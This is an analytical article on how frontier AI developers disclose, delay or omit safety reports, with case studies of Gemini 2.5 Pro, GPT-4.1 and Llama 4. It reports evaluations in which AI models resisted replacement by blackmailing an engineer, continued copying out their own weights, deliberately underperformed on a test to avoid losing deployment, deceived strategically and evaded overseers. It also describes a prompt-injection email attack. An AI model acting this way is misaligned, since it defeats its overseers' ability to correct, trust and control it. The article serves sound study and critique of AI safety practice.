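# AI developers that release frontier models with little or no disclosure about misalignment

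## Safety reports, and the claim that developers stress misuse

A system card is a developer's report on what an AI model is for, how the developer tested it, and which risks the developer knows of. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, have promised to publish these reports for their major releases. Since spring 2025, several of them have published reports late, with little detail, or not at all. Some critics also suspect that developers prefer to write about what bad people might do with their models to avoid writing about what the models might do by themselves. This suspicion needs different evidence from the complaint about missing reports.

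### What a full report contains

Some companies call the document a model card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on the format, treats the model card as one part of a larger system card. It describes the list of known weaknesses as the most useful part for an organisation adopting the system, because the list shows where to add controls. Companies use the terms more loosely. OpenAI publishes system cards and Google publishes model cards, while Meta has used "system card" for a library of 22 documents on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as the ranking of feeds and search. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025), the Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn treated the two names as synonyms.

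Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much a full report can cover in more than 120 pages. It describes the training data and the release decision, then reports refusal rates for harmful requests, tests of resistance to hidden instructions planted in web pages or emails, and assessments of the model's alignment and welfare. A chapter on reward hacking follows, in which a model satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task. The last and longest part covers dangerous capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous work, and cyberattacks.

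The figures are specific enough for an outsider to compare models. Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43% of clearly prohibited requests, compared with 98.96% for its predecessor, and Anthropic attributed part of the small decline to the new model's greater ability in biology. The company also kept a changelog, where it noted in September 2025 that it had corrected the numbers for one coding test.

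The account of the release decision matters most for judging other companies. Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and which results would delay or restrict a release. Under this framework, one internal team tested several versions of Claude Opus 4, including some without safety training, and a second team criticised the first team's findings. The chief executive and a designated officer then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards.

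### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help. Anthropic's tests include an example in which a user asks how to write ransomware that will spread through a company's network. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an example from research by OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research. A model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and it reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. No user had asked it to do this. Companies often put misalignment risks under "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system.

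*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is the adversary. It also describes a case that involves both, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who did the underlying research at OpenAI, proposed dropping the distinction. It is still useful for reading safety reports, because the two risks call for different tests and a company can run one set without the other.

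Those tests also come in two kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, for instance whether it can break into a practice computer network. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice, for instance whether it lies to an engineer who is about to switch it off. It's tempting to match capability with misuse and propensity with misalignment, but the pairs cross. Anthropic measured whether Claude Opus 4 would go along with malicious coding requests, which is a question of propensity about misuse. It also measured whether the model could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, a capability that bears on misalignment. (The model consistently failed at this: it could do the harmful task, but only in ways the monitor found obvious.)

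Propensity results deserve more caution than capability results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. Partly for this reason, a researcher writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks that companies overstate the reliability of the alignment assessments in their current system cards. So even a report with a long chapter on misalignment may leave the reader fairly uncertain about the model's alignment.

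### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The seven companies did not include Elon Musk's xAI.

The reporting duty is the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should include:

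- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly publish them;
- limitations in performance that affect how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

The White House document has two gaps that became important later. It covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so a company can argue that a particular release isn't covered. It also sets no deadline for the reports. Nolan and Kahn judged Google by whether it had published its report by the release date, which is the natural reading of a promise to report on "releases", but the document doesn't require the report to come out on the same day as the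 model.

In 2023 the companies agreed to give significant attention in their adversarial testing to weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and the control of physical systems, societal harms such as discrimination, and a model's capacity to copy itself. Self-copying is the item closest to misalignment, but it is a capability. The list omits deception, hidden goals and resistance to correction. A company that followed it faithfully would have produced a report mostly about misuse and social harm, even without any motive to hide anything.

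The second set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has sixteen signatories, and this time Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all among them. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it they would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

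The Seoul text is looser about publication. The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They also affirmed the earlier practice of publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but without the itemised contents of 2023. xAI, which signed only in Seoul, therefore promised a framework and general public reporting, but not the detailed report that Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to. The text again does not name misalignment. Risk assessments are to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and each company chooses which severe risks its framework covers.

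On paper, the companies largely did what they had said they would do about frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by March 2025, including all four above.

### The misuse-emphasis hypothesis

The misuse-emphasis hypothesis is the claim that developers have an incentive to stress misuse by outsiders over the misalignment of their own systems, and that they act on it. The argument is that a developer can blame a criminal who uses its model to write ransomware, but if the model itself lies to its operator or sabotages its task, the fault lies in the product and only the developer can be blamed. A developer that wants customers, investors and lawmakers to trust its product would therefore prefer to discuss misuse.

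No paper seems to set out the hypothesis in full and serve as its standard citation. The closest related argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* says that the leading laboratories "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems". This alleges a motive, or at least a pattern, but it concerns overconfidence in general, and Anthropic's framework is one of the five documents it criticises. A survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), describes Google DeepMind's framework as "mostly about misuse risks", with a section on deceptive alignment added in February 2025. This supports the claim that developers stress misuse, but only for one company and one document,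 and it doesn't address the incentive.

The clearest illustration of the incentive to stress misuse is a lawsuit against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Futurism reported that OpenAI's answer that November argued that, if anything could count as a cause, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product had contributed to the harm. The company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The filing shows that a developer facing liability can find the word "misuse" useful, but it is weak evidence about system cards, which different people write for a different purpose.

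The reasoning about blame is also weaker than it seems, because people harmed by misuse can sometimes reasonably blame the developer as well as the user. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would readily plan terrorist attacks when instructed to, and its fixes included restoring a training dataset that it had accidentally left out.

People also disagree about which terms excuse developers. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) objected that calling a catastrophe an "accident" absolves the people who built the system. If he is right, developers who want an excuse could talk about accidents instead of misuse. Rohin Shah replied under the post that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, reported that ordinary listeners tend to assume AI catastrophe means somebody using AI to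 kill on purpose, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise. This suggests that developers may stress misuse because audiences understand it, rather than to avoid blame. CSIS similarly observes that policymakers are starting to address misuse but know less about misalignment.

Some evidence goes against the claim that developers stress misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers name in model cards with recorded incidents. Malicious use accounts for 4% of the risks in the cards and over 22% of the recorded harms. By that measure, developers say too little about misuse. However, the percentages pool many developers, so they don't show what any one frontier company does.

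### The counterexample of Claude Opus 4

The Claude Opus 4 system card, the first in which Anthropic included a broad alignment assessment, is again the best single piece of evidence against the hypothesis in its general form. In one group of tests, Anthropic cast the model as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing the model's values, and the rate was higher when the replacement seemed to have different values.

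Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When given other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore applies to that forced choice and does not estimate how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. But the company also published findings that sound less contrived. Once the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic addressed this only late in training, so the behaviour was largely still present in the released version. The card also reports that Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version, found more strategic deception in it than in any frontier model Apollo had previously studied.

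Overall, the card reported much concerning behaviour but no coherent hidden goals and no major new risk. A sceptic may think this verdict too mild. Still, a company trying to steer attention towards misuse by outsiders would hardly have published the blackmail result, so the claim that developers stress misuse isn't true of all of them. It could still be true of OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, which can only be checked in their own documents.

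### Silence and selection

Developers can disclose too little in two ways. General non-disclosure means publishing little about any risk, including misuse and misalignment. Selective disclosure means publishing results on misuse while leaving out or playing down results on misalignment. Only selective disclosure fits the claim that developers stress misuse. A company that releases a model with no report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025, has not stressed misuse, and the missing report is as consistent with haste, thin staffing or indifference as with a wish to hide misalignment.

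Selective disclosure is hard to establish. A company whose report has a chapter on bioweapons and nothing on deception may be disclosing selectively, or it may have worked from the 2023 list. The case is stronger if the company ran misalignment tests and withheld the results, but outsiders can rarely see that. It is also stronger if the company published such results for one model and omitted them for the next, which anyone can check by comparing successive reports.

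For each release, it helps to establish first whether a safety report exists, and then how many days or weeks after the model it appeared. Even if a late report is excellent, people have already been using the model, and outside experts have lost the chance to object before launch. The next things to check are which tests the company ran for misuse and which for misalignment, and whether it gave results or only assurances.

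Published safety reports tend to be weakest on which results could have stopped the release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), pointed out that the 2023 commitments do not explicitly connect test results to the decision to deploy. A later LessWrong critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, uses OpenAI's biology tests as an example. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. The frameworks have grown since then, and California has written some disclosure duties into law, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides.

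Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 is open to the same criticism about misalignment. In explaining its release decision, Anthropic tied the level of safeguards to capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but it gave no rate of blackmail or deception that would have prevented the release.

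## Spring 2025: Google and OpenAI release models before or without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Anyone could use the model for free, and Google claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". When Nolan and Kahn asked about the missing report, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that Google had tested the model internally before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A day later, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini instead told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

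### The April card

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after it released the model. The card has seven numbered pages and a cover, though press reports usually give its length as six. The first four pages describe the architecture, training data and Google's chips, and include a table of benchmark scores.

The safety results consist of five automated scores, which Google gave only as changes from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points for text and by 4.2 points for questions about images. Google left out the starting rates, so readers couldn't tell whether violations had become rare or only slightly less common. It described the violation rates in a separate set of tests as "low" but gave no figure. It named "over-refusals and tone" as the main safety limitations, because the model sometimes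 refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

The card contained no results on weapons, cyberattacks or deception, which Google DeepMind tests for under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Gülen (2025) reported that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project were disappointed by how sparse the card was and faulted it for not mentioning the framework. A copy saved on 19 April names the framework in one line of a list of evaluation types. Either Google added the line within three days or the critics missed it, but it makes little difference to their complaint because the line comes with no results.

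Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, was harsher, calling the documentation "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still hadn't finished them. He also allowed that Google might have the results and be holding them back until it released the model to all users.

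Google's later edits give his suspicion some support. In April Google wrote that it had run its evaluations, including the framework's tests, "prior to release". The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, no longer contains that phrase. Google moved the framework's tests to a separate section, where it explained that results for the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google's spokesperson also hadn't mentioned the framework's tests in the 2 April statement. Google didn't date the tests, so this doesn't prove that they were unfinished in March.

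### What Google added in May and June

Google published most of the missing information before its June technical report, although accounts of the case often skip from the April card to that report. In April it had promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", and it then put the results into a longer version of the card. Howays (2025) dates a 17-page version to 28 April, and the 9 May version is the same length. The public therefore waited 34 to 45 days for the framework's results.

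The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds well below these levels to give early warning. In the May card, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google said it was speeding up its safeguards in response. By then, the public had been using the model for at least a month without knowing about the warning.

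Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, 84 days after the release. Its results on misuse are fairly detailed. In Google's own tests, the model gave accurate and sometimes actionable answers about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but it did not consistently get a malicious user past the hardest steps. Google did not ask open-ended questions about chemical weapons and left chemistry to outside testers. In cybersecurity, the model solved 6 of 12 challenges at the level of an experienced professional, compared with 4 of 12 in the May card. Google also tested whether an attacker could make the model leak a user's private information by hiding instructions in an email. The most effective of three attack methods succeeded in 63.8% of scenarios, which was an improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro but still a high rate for a product that reads people's email.

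Google used two sets of tests for deceptive alignment. The stealth tests gave the model a devious objective and checked whether it could reach that objective without raising suspicion. In one, the model acts as a customer-support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible while following company rules. It can raise its count by cheating, but only if an overseer doesn't catch it. The situational-awareness tests checked whether the model could work out facts about the computer environment it was running in and change that environment to suit its goal. For example, it may have to switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

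Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of the 5 stealth challenges and 2 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. It succeeded in about 44% of attempts at the stealth challenge Decision Sabotage and about 35% at another, Oversight Pattern, which Google described as similar to human performance. It failed all 50 attempts on 8 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, at which a model is good enough at both skills that Google could no longer rule out it significantly undermining human control.

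These are all capability evaluations. Google told the model to be devious and measured how well it did, so a low score is reassuring about what the model could do but doesn't show what it would do unprompted. Google also ran the deceptive-alignment tests on an old version of the model, from March, and the June report gives the same figures as the May card, 2 in 5 and 2 in 11. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version because the March version had crossed the alert threshold for cyber capabilities. That was a sensible priority, but Google reported no misalignment test of the version that became generally available.

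An outside group, which Google did not name in the report, came closer to measuring propensity. It gave the May version of the model goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage, and part of the work tested whether the model tended to deceive a user or developer about what it had done. Google summarized the findings in a few sentences, without numbers. The testers thought that Gemini's capability for scheming was similar to that of other models, and that it was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed. This implies that it schemed in some runs, but Google did not give the rate. Anthropic had published such a rate for blackmail a month earlier.

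Google was just as brief about the outside tests of misuse. It reported a "marked increase" in cyber ability and said that weapons plans were too general to help a malicious actor, again without giving figures. Google seems to report outside testing briefly in general, rather than to be playing down misalignment in particular.

### Google's replies and the wording of its promises

Google defended itself by calling the release experimental, and later a preview. The 2023 White House commitments don't exempt such releases, and a model that anyone can use for free is public in the ordinary sense. The model was probably also above the industry frontier, though this is slightly less clear. In Google's own April table, it scored 84.0% on a test of graduate-level science, higher than any rival's single-attempt score, but it scored 63.8% on a coding test, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored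 70.3%. Nolan and Kahn thought the model almost certainly fell within the commitments' scope, and Google doesn't seem to have argued otherwise. Google also weakened its defense by publishing both the April and May cards while the model was still a preview.

The exemption can also be permanent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's reports, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro and notes in a footnote that Google released the model only as experimental. Google and outside groups had tested 2.0 Pro, but some of its scores appeared publicly only as comparisons in the documents on 2.5 Pro. If the "experimental" label excuses a company from reporting, the company can avoid ever publishing a report by keeping the label.

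Google also said that it publishes a detailed report "once per model family". The 2023 commitments call for a report on each significant release and don't mention families. Google has a partial defence, because the word "significant" leaves room to skip minor variants. A short card for each model and a long report for the family could also satisfy the text if the card covered the required items. Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which are given further training for a purpose such as coding and can behave quite differently from the original model.

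Of the four items required by the 2023 list, the April card properly covered only limitations in performance, such as hallucination. Its safety evaluations left out dangerous capabilities, it did not cover societal risks such as bias, and Google stated that the scores did not include adversarial testing by people. The June report covers all four items. It includes the finding on bias that the model was more likely to make unfounded inferences about people in photographs if they had lighter skin.

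Google's broadest reply was that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". This is defensible on timing, because the commitments set no deadline, so a report published after 84 days still counts. But on that reading the commitments are nearly useless to people who use a model in its first weeks, and I doubt that the governments that announced them understood them that way.

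### Government testers and the lawmakers' letter

Google's weakest point was its silence about outside testers. The Seoul commitments require a company to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing its models' risks. A company can therefore say that no outsiders took part, but it can't decline to answer. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, which had evaluated earlier Gemini models. Google did not answer that question. In its June report, Google wrote that it involves "a government body" when a model has new capabilities, but it described the groups that tested 2.5 Pro as civil society and commercial organisations, which left it unclear whether the institute had tested the model.

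On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed it; PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and asked it to publish safety reports on a set timetable, name its outside testers, and say when the testing took place. They also asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, which would end the exemption for previews.

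Google told Nolan that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute had been among those who checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March, but did not say exactly when. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

Giving the institute late access does not in itself clearly breach the Seoul text, which asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". But it left the British government's testers no chance to warn anyone before the launch. Google's failure to explain their role for five months is harder to reconcile with the text. That failure was not specific to misalignment, since Google said nothing about government testing of any kind.

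### GPT-4.1 and the frontier exemption

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning, according to Kahn and Nolan, was that its o3 and o4-mini models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

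The comparison with o3 is fair but incomplete. In the table that Google compiled for its May card from the companies' own figures, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on the test of graduate-level science and 54.6% on a coding test, while o3 scored 83.3% and 69.1%. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1. On the coding test, GPT-4.1 beat two OpenAI models that were already out, o3-mini (49.3%) and GPT-4.5 (38.0%), whose scores are in Google's April table. (The companies used different set-ups, so small gaps mean little.) Coding was also the main use for which OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1. Whether the model was at the frontier on its launch day therefore depends on the task and on whether unreleased models count.

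The 2023 commitments don't settle whether OpenAI had to publish a report on GPT-4.1. If the frontier means GPT-4 and the other models that the White House named in 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably above it and OpenAI had to publish one. If the frontier moves with each new release, OpenAI didn't have to. On that second reading, a developer has to report on a model only when it judges the model to be the strongest available, so a cheaper or faster model can reach far more people than the flagship without a report.

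A month after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI began offering it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and gave free users a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). A researcher at SplxAI, a firm that had tested the model's security, told CyberScoop he expected many businesses to switch to it from GPT-4o because OpenAI's marketing compared the two. His team needed four to five hours to write instructions that made GPT-4.1 behave securely. Businesses with less expertise would probably reuse their old instructions, and a system card could have warned them about the risk.

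OpenAI's choice of risk categories similarly affects what it discloses. In the same week, it revised its safety framework and removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks it assesses before a release. Kahn and Nolan reported that some governance experts praised the revision for its clarity, while it alarmed others.

OpenAI had also been late earlier in the year. According to Nolan and Kahn, it published the system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, "weeks after" releasing the tool.

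### Misalignment or all risks

Haste explains Google's record at least as well as concealment does. The April card left out results on every severe risk, and Google published its weapons and hacking results no sooner than its stealth results. If it had wanted to draw attention to misuse, it could have put the weapons and cyber results in the April card and left deception for later. The most awkward finding in the May card, the cyber warning, was also about misuse. The critics didn't accuse Google of hiding misalignment either. Bankston's example of a missing result was a test of whether the model would give bioweapon instructions, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed the pressure on companies to be first.

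OpenAI likewise published no safety report for GPT-4.1, leaving out information about both misuse and misalignment. It based this decision on a rule about which models need a report, and it published one for o3 and o4-mini the same week.

The rule is nevertheless harder to defend for misalignment. If a stronger model can't give a novice serious help with a bioweapon, a weaker one probably can't either, so a report on o3 offers some reassurance about GPT-4.1. But a model's tendency to deceive its users doesn't necessarily follow its benchmark scores, so only tests of GPT-4.1 itself, not OpenAI's report on o3, could have shown whether it was more or less honest than o3.

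## April 2025: Meta's Llama 4 and a policy limited to misuse

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights on 5 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI launched GPT-4.1. Anyone who accepts the licence can download the models, run them on their own hardware and train them further. Unlike Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta published a model card at launch. The card contains little about safety, but two months earlier Meta had published a safety framework that set out which risks it would treat as catastrophic, all of them forms of misuse.

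### What the model card reports

Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the card for both models, includes no numbers on safety. It does include 18 rows of benchmark scores, a training time of 7.38 million processor-hours, and an estimate that training emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Meta names three critical risk areas. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Meta says it used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious actors plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks, but it doesn't report the results. For radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it mentions only general checks against its content policies. On child safety, a team of experts assessed the model's ability to produce harmful material, and Meta used their findings in further training but didn't publish them.

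Meta gave a conclusion only for the third area, cyberattacks. It identified the abilities an attacker would need, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, and used challenges to test Llama 4 and some "peer models" for them. It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". It gave no scores, did not name the peer models, and did not explain what result would have led to a different conclusion.

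The card contains nothing on deception, sabotage or loss of control. Meta says its testers tried "reprogramming the model to act in potentially harmful ways", but there a person causes the harm. It also warns that the model may give inaccurate or objectionable answers, an ordinary disclaimer about errors. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public documents, describes another of the company's methods that also treats the user as the adversary, in which an automated tester imitates an attacker of medium skill over a conversation of several turns.

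Meta was more specific about making the model less cautious. It had tried to reduce refusals of harmless requests and remove "preachy" language. It also suggested instructions for developers to give the model, including one never to lecture people. These may well be improvements, but developers can't learn from them how the model behaves when a request is dangerous or when its instructions conflict.

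The 2023 list has four items. The card covers limitations in a general paragraph and omits societal risks such as bias. Meta described the other two, safety evaluations and adversarial testing, but gave almost no results.

### Six catastrophic outcomes

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, as it had promised to do at the Seoul summit. In the announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the company described the focus as cybersecurity threats and the risks from chemical and biological weapons. In version 1.1 of the framework, which it still described as a first iteration, Meta (2025) listed six outcomes that it wanted to prevent:

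- an automated attack, from start to finish, on a company network that follows the best security practices;
- the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them;
- widespread economic damage from automated, long-running scams;
- the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill;
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people;
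- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

For each outcome, Meta described one or more "threat scenarios", or ways someone might use a model to cause it. In the scam scenario, for instance, a model runs the whole fraud, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta then rated models by how much they would help with such a scenario.

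| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | It gives no significant help with a threat scenario. | Meta may release it. |
| High | It gives significant help but does not make a scenario possible. | Meta does not release it, restricts access to a core research team, and adds safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate. |
| Critical | It would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. | Meta stops development and restricts access to a small number of experts. |

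Meta's written promise to stop development is a serious commitment, but how much it binds the company depends on the word "uniquely". The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, asked whether a model would still count as uniquely enabling an attack if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also make the attack possible. In version 1.1, Meta defines the term to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this would allow Meta to keep developing a dangerous model if a competitor already offered an equally dangerous one.

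Meta can also move a model down from the critical threshold by revising the framework. If a model seems to make a scenario possible, Meta pauses development and looks for other obstacles between that scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds it to the framework as a new scenario, and the model can drop to "high". This is somewhat logical, because an attacker who still faces a real obstacle can't cause the catastrophe. But Meta alone decides whether the obstacle is real. It set no numerical limits because it considered the science of evaluation too immature for them.

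### How the framework leaves out loss of control

Version 1.1 does not list loss of control as a risk area, and accounts of the original version describe the same scope. In the week the original was released, the Center for AI Policy wrote that the framework "exclusively focuses on misuse risk" and found it strange that Meta had ignored AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. 9to5Mac described both high-risk and critical-risk systems as capable of aiding cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

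Meta came closest to an explanation when it wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes, rather than on "a wide range of theoretical risks" arising from capabilities that "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". It did not name those risks. Loss of control is the most likely candidate, because other developers had already included risks from a model's autonomy in their frameworks. METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, and the dangers they covered included models that copy themselves or automate AI research, as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

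Meta's method would have excluded misalignment even if nobody had decided to leave it off the list. Meta defined threat modelling as identifying "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe. Under that definition somebody has to be using the model, so a scenario in which the model causes the catastrophe against everyone's wishes doesn't qualify. (In 2026, when it added loss of control, the company changed the wording in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to refer to scenarios "involving human threat actors", which implies that there are others.)

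Without that definition, loss of control could arguably have met Meta's four criteria for inclusion. Three of them required an outcome to be catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that people can no longer correct fits all three. The other required the outcome to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace how it would come about and simulate at least one step. Meta could have argued that nobody had convincingly traced the path to a catastrophe, but it would have been harder to argue that no step could be simulated, since Google was running its stealth and situational-awareness tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks.

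Meta's framework mentions deception once, as a capability that could make test results unreliable. It also mentions automated AI research, as something that might make a model more useful to an attacker. Meta therefore considered two of the main concerns about misalignment only where they affected its assessment of misuse.

### Why the framework is stronger evidence than a missing report

The limited scope of Meta's framework is harder to attribute to haste than OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1. Meta had more than eight months after the Seoul summit to write the framework and three published frameworks to learn from. It set criteria for which risks to include and gave a reason for excluding others. METR still listed the framework in December 2025, so Meta did not quickly correct it.

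Meta had decided before Llama 4 that only misuse could put a model over a threshold, so even a strong tendency to deceive users would not have stopped the release under this policy. Meta also said that the framework doesn't cover every risk the company assesses or every test it runs. It may have tested Llama 4 for deception outside the framework, but it reported no such test in the card.

All this supports the claim that Meta stressed misuse over misalignment, but it is much weaker evidence of why. The hypothesis also requires that Meta had an incentive to do this, and at least three other explanations could account for the same document.

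### Open weights

The best defence of Meta's focus on misuse is that it lets people download its models. Once someone has downloaded Llama 4, Meta can't monitor what they do with it, cut off their access, or prevent them from training away its safety behaviour. The licence allows modification, and a compressed version of Scout fits on a single data-centre chip. Meta offers filters such as Llama Guard, which screens prompts and answers, but downloaders don't have to use them. A company that keeps its models on its own servers has more ways to stop a criminal, so it made sense for Meta to pay particular attention to misuse. The risk of a model secretly copying its weights off the developer's servers also matters less for Llama 4, because Meta has already published the weights.

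This explains Meta's concern about misuse better than its omission of misalignment. If an open model turns out to deceive the businesses that use it, Meta can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people already have, which is a reason to test for deception more carefully before release. The framework also covers models that Meta uses internally or only in its own products. A model at the high threshold would stay inside the company, where its researchers could keep working on it. In those cases Meta is in much the same position as a developer of closed models, but it still did not count loss of control as a risk.

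The reported tests also don't look like those of a company mainly worried about people who download the model to misuse it. For common applications such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama together with Llama Guard 3, a filter that a malicious user would leave out. The card has no results for a version with its safety training removed, which a serious attacker would probably use.

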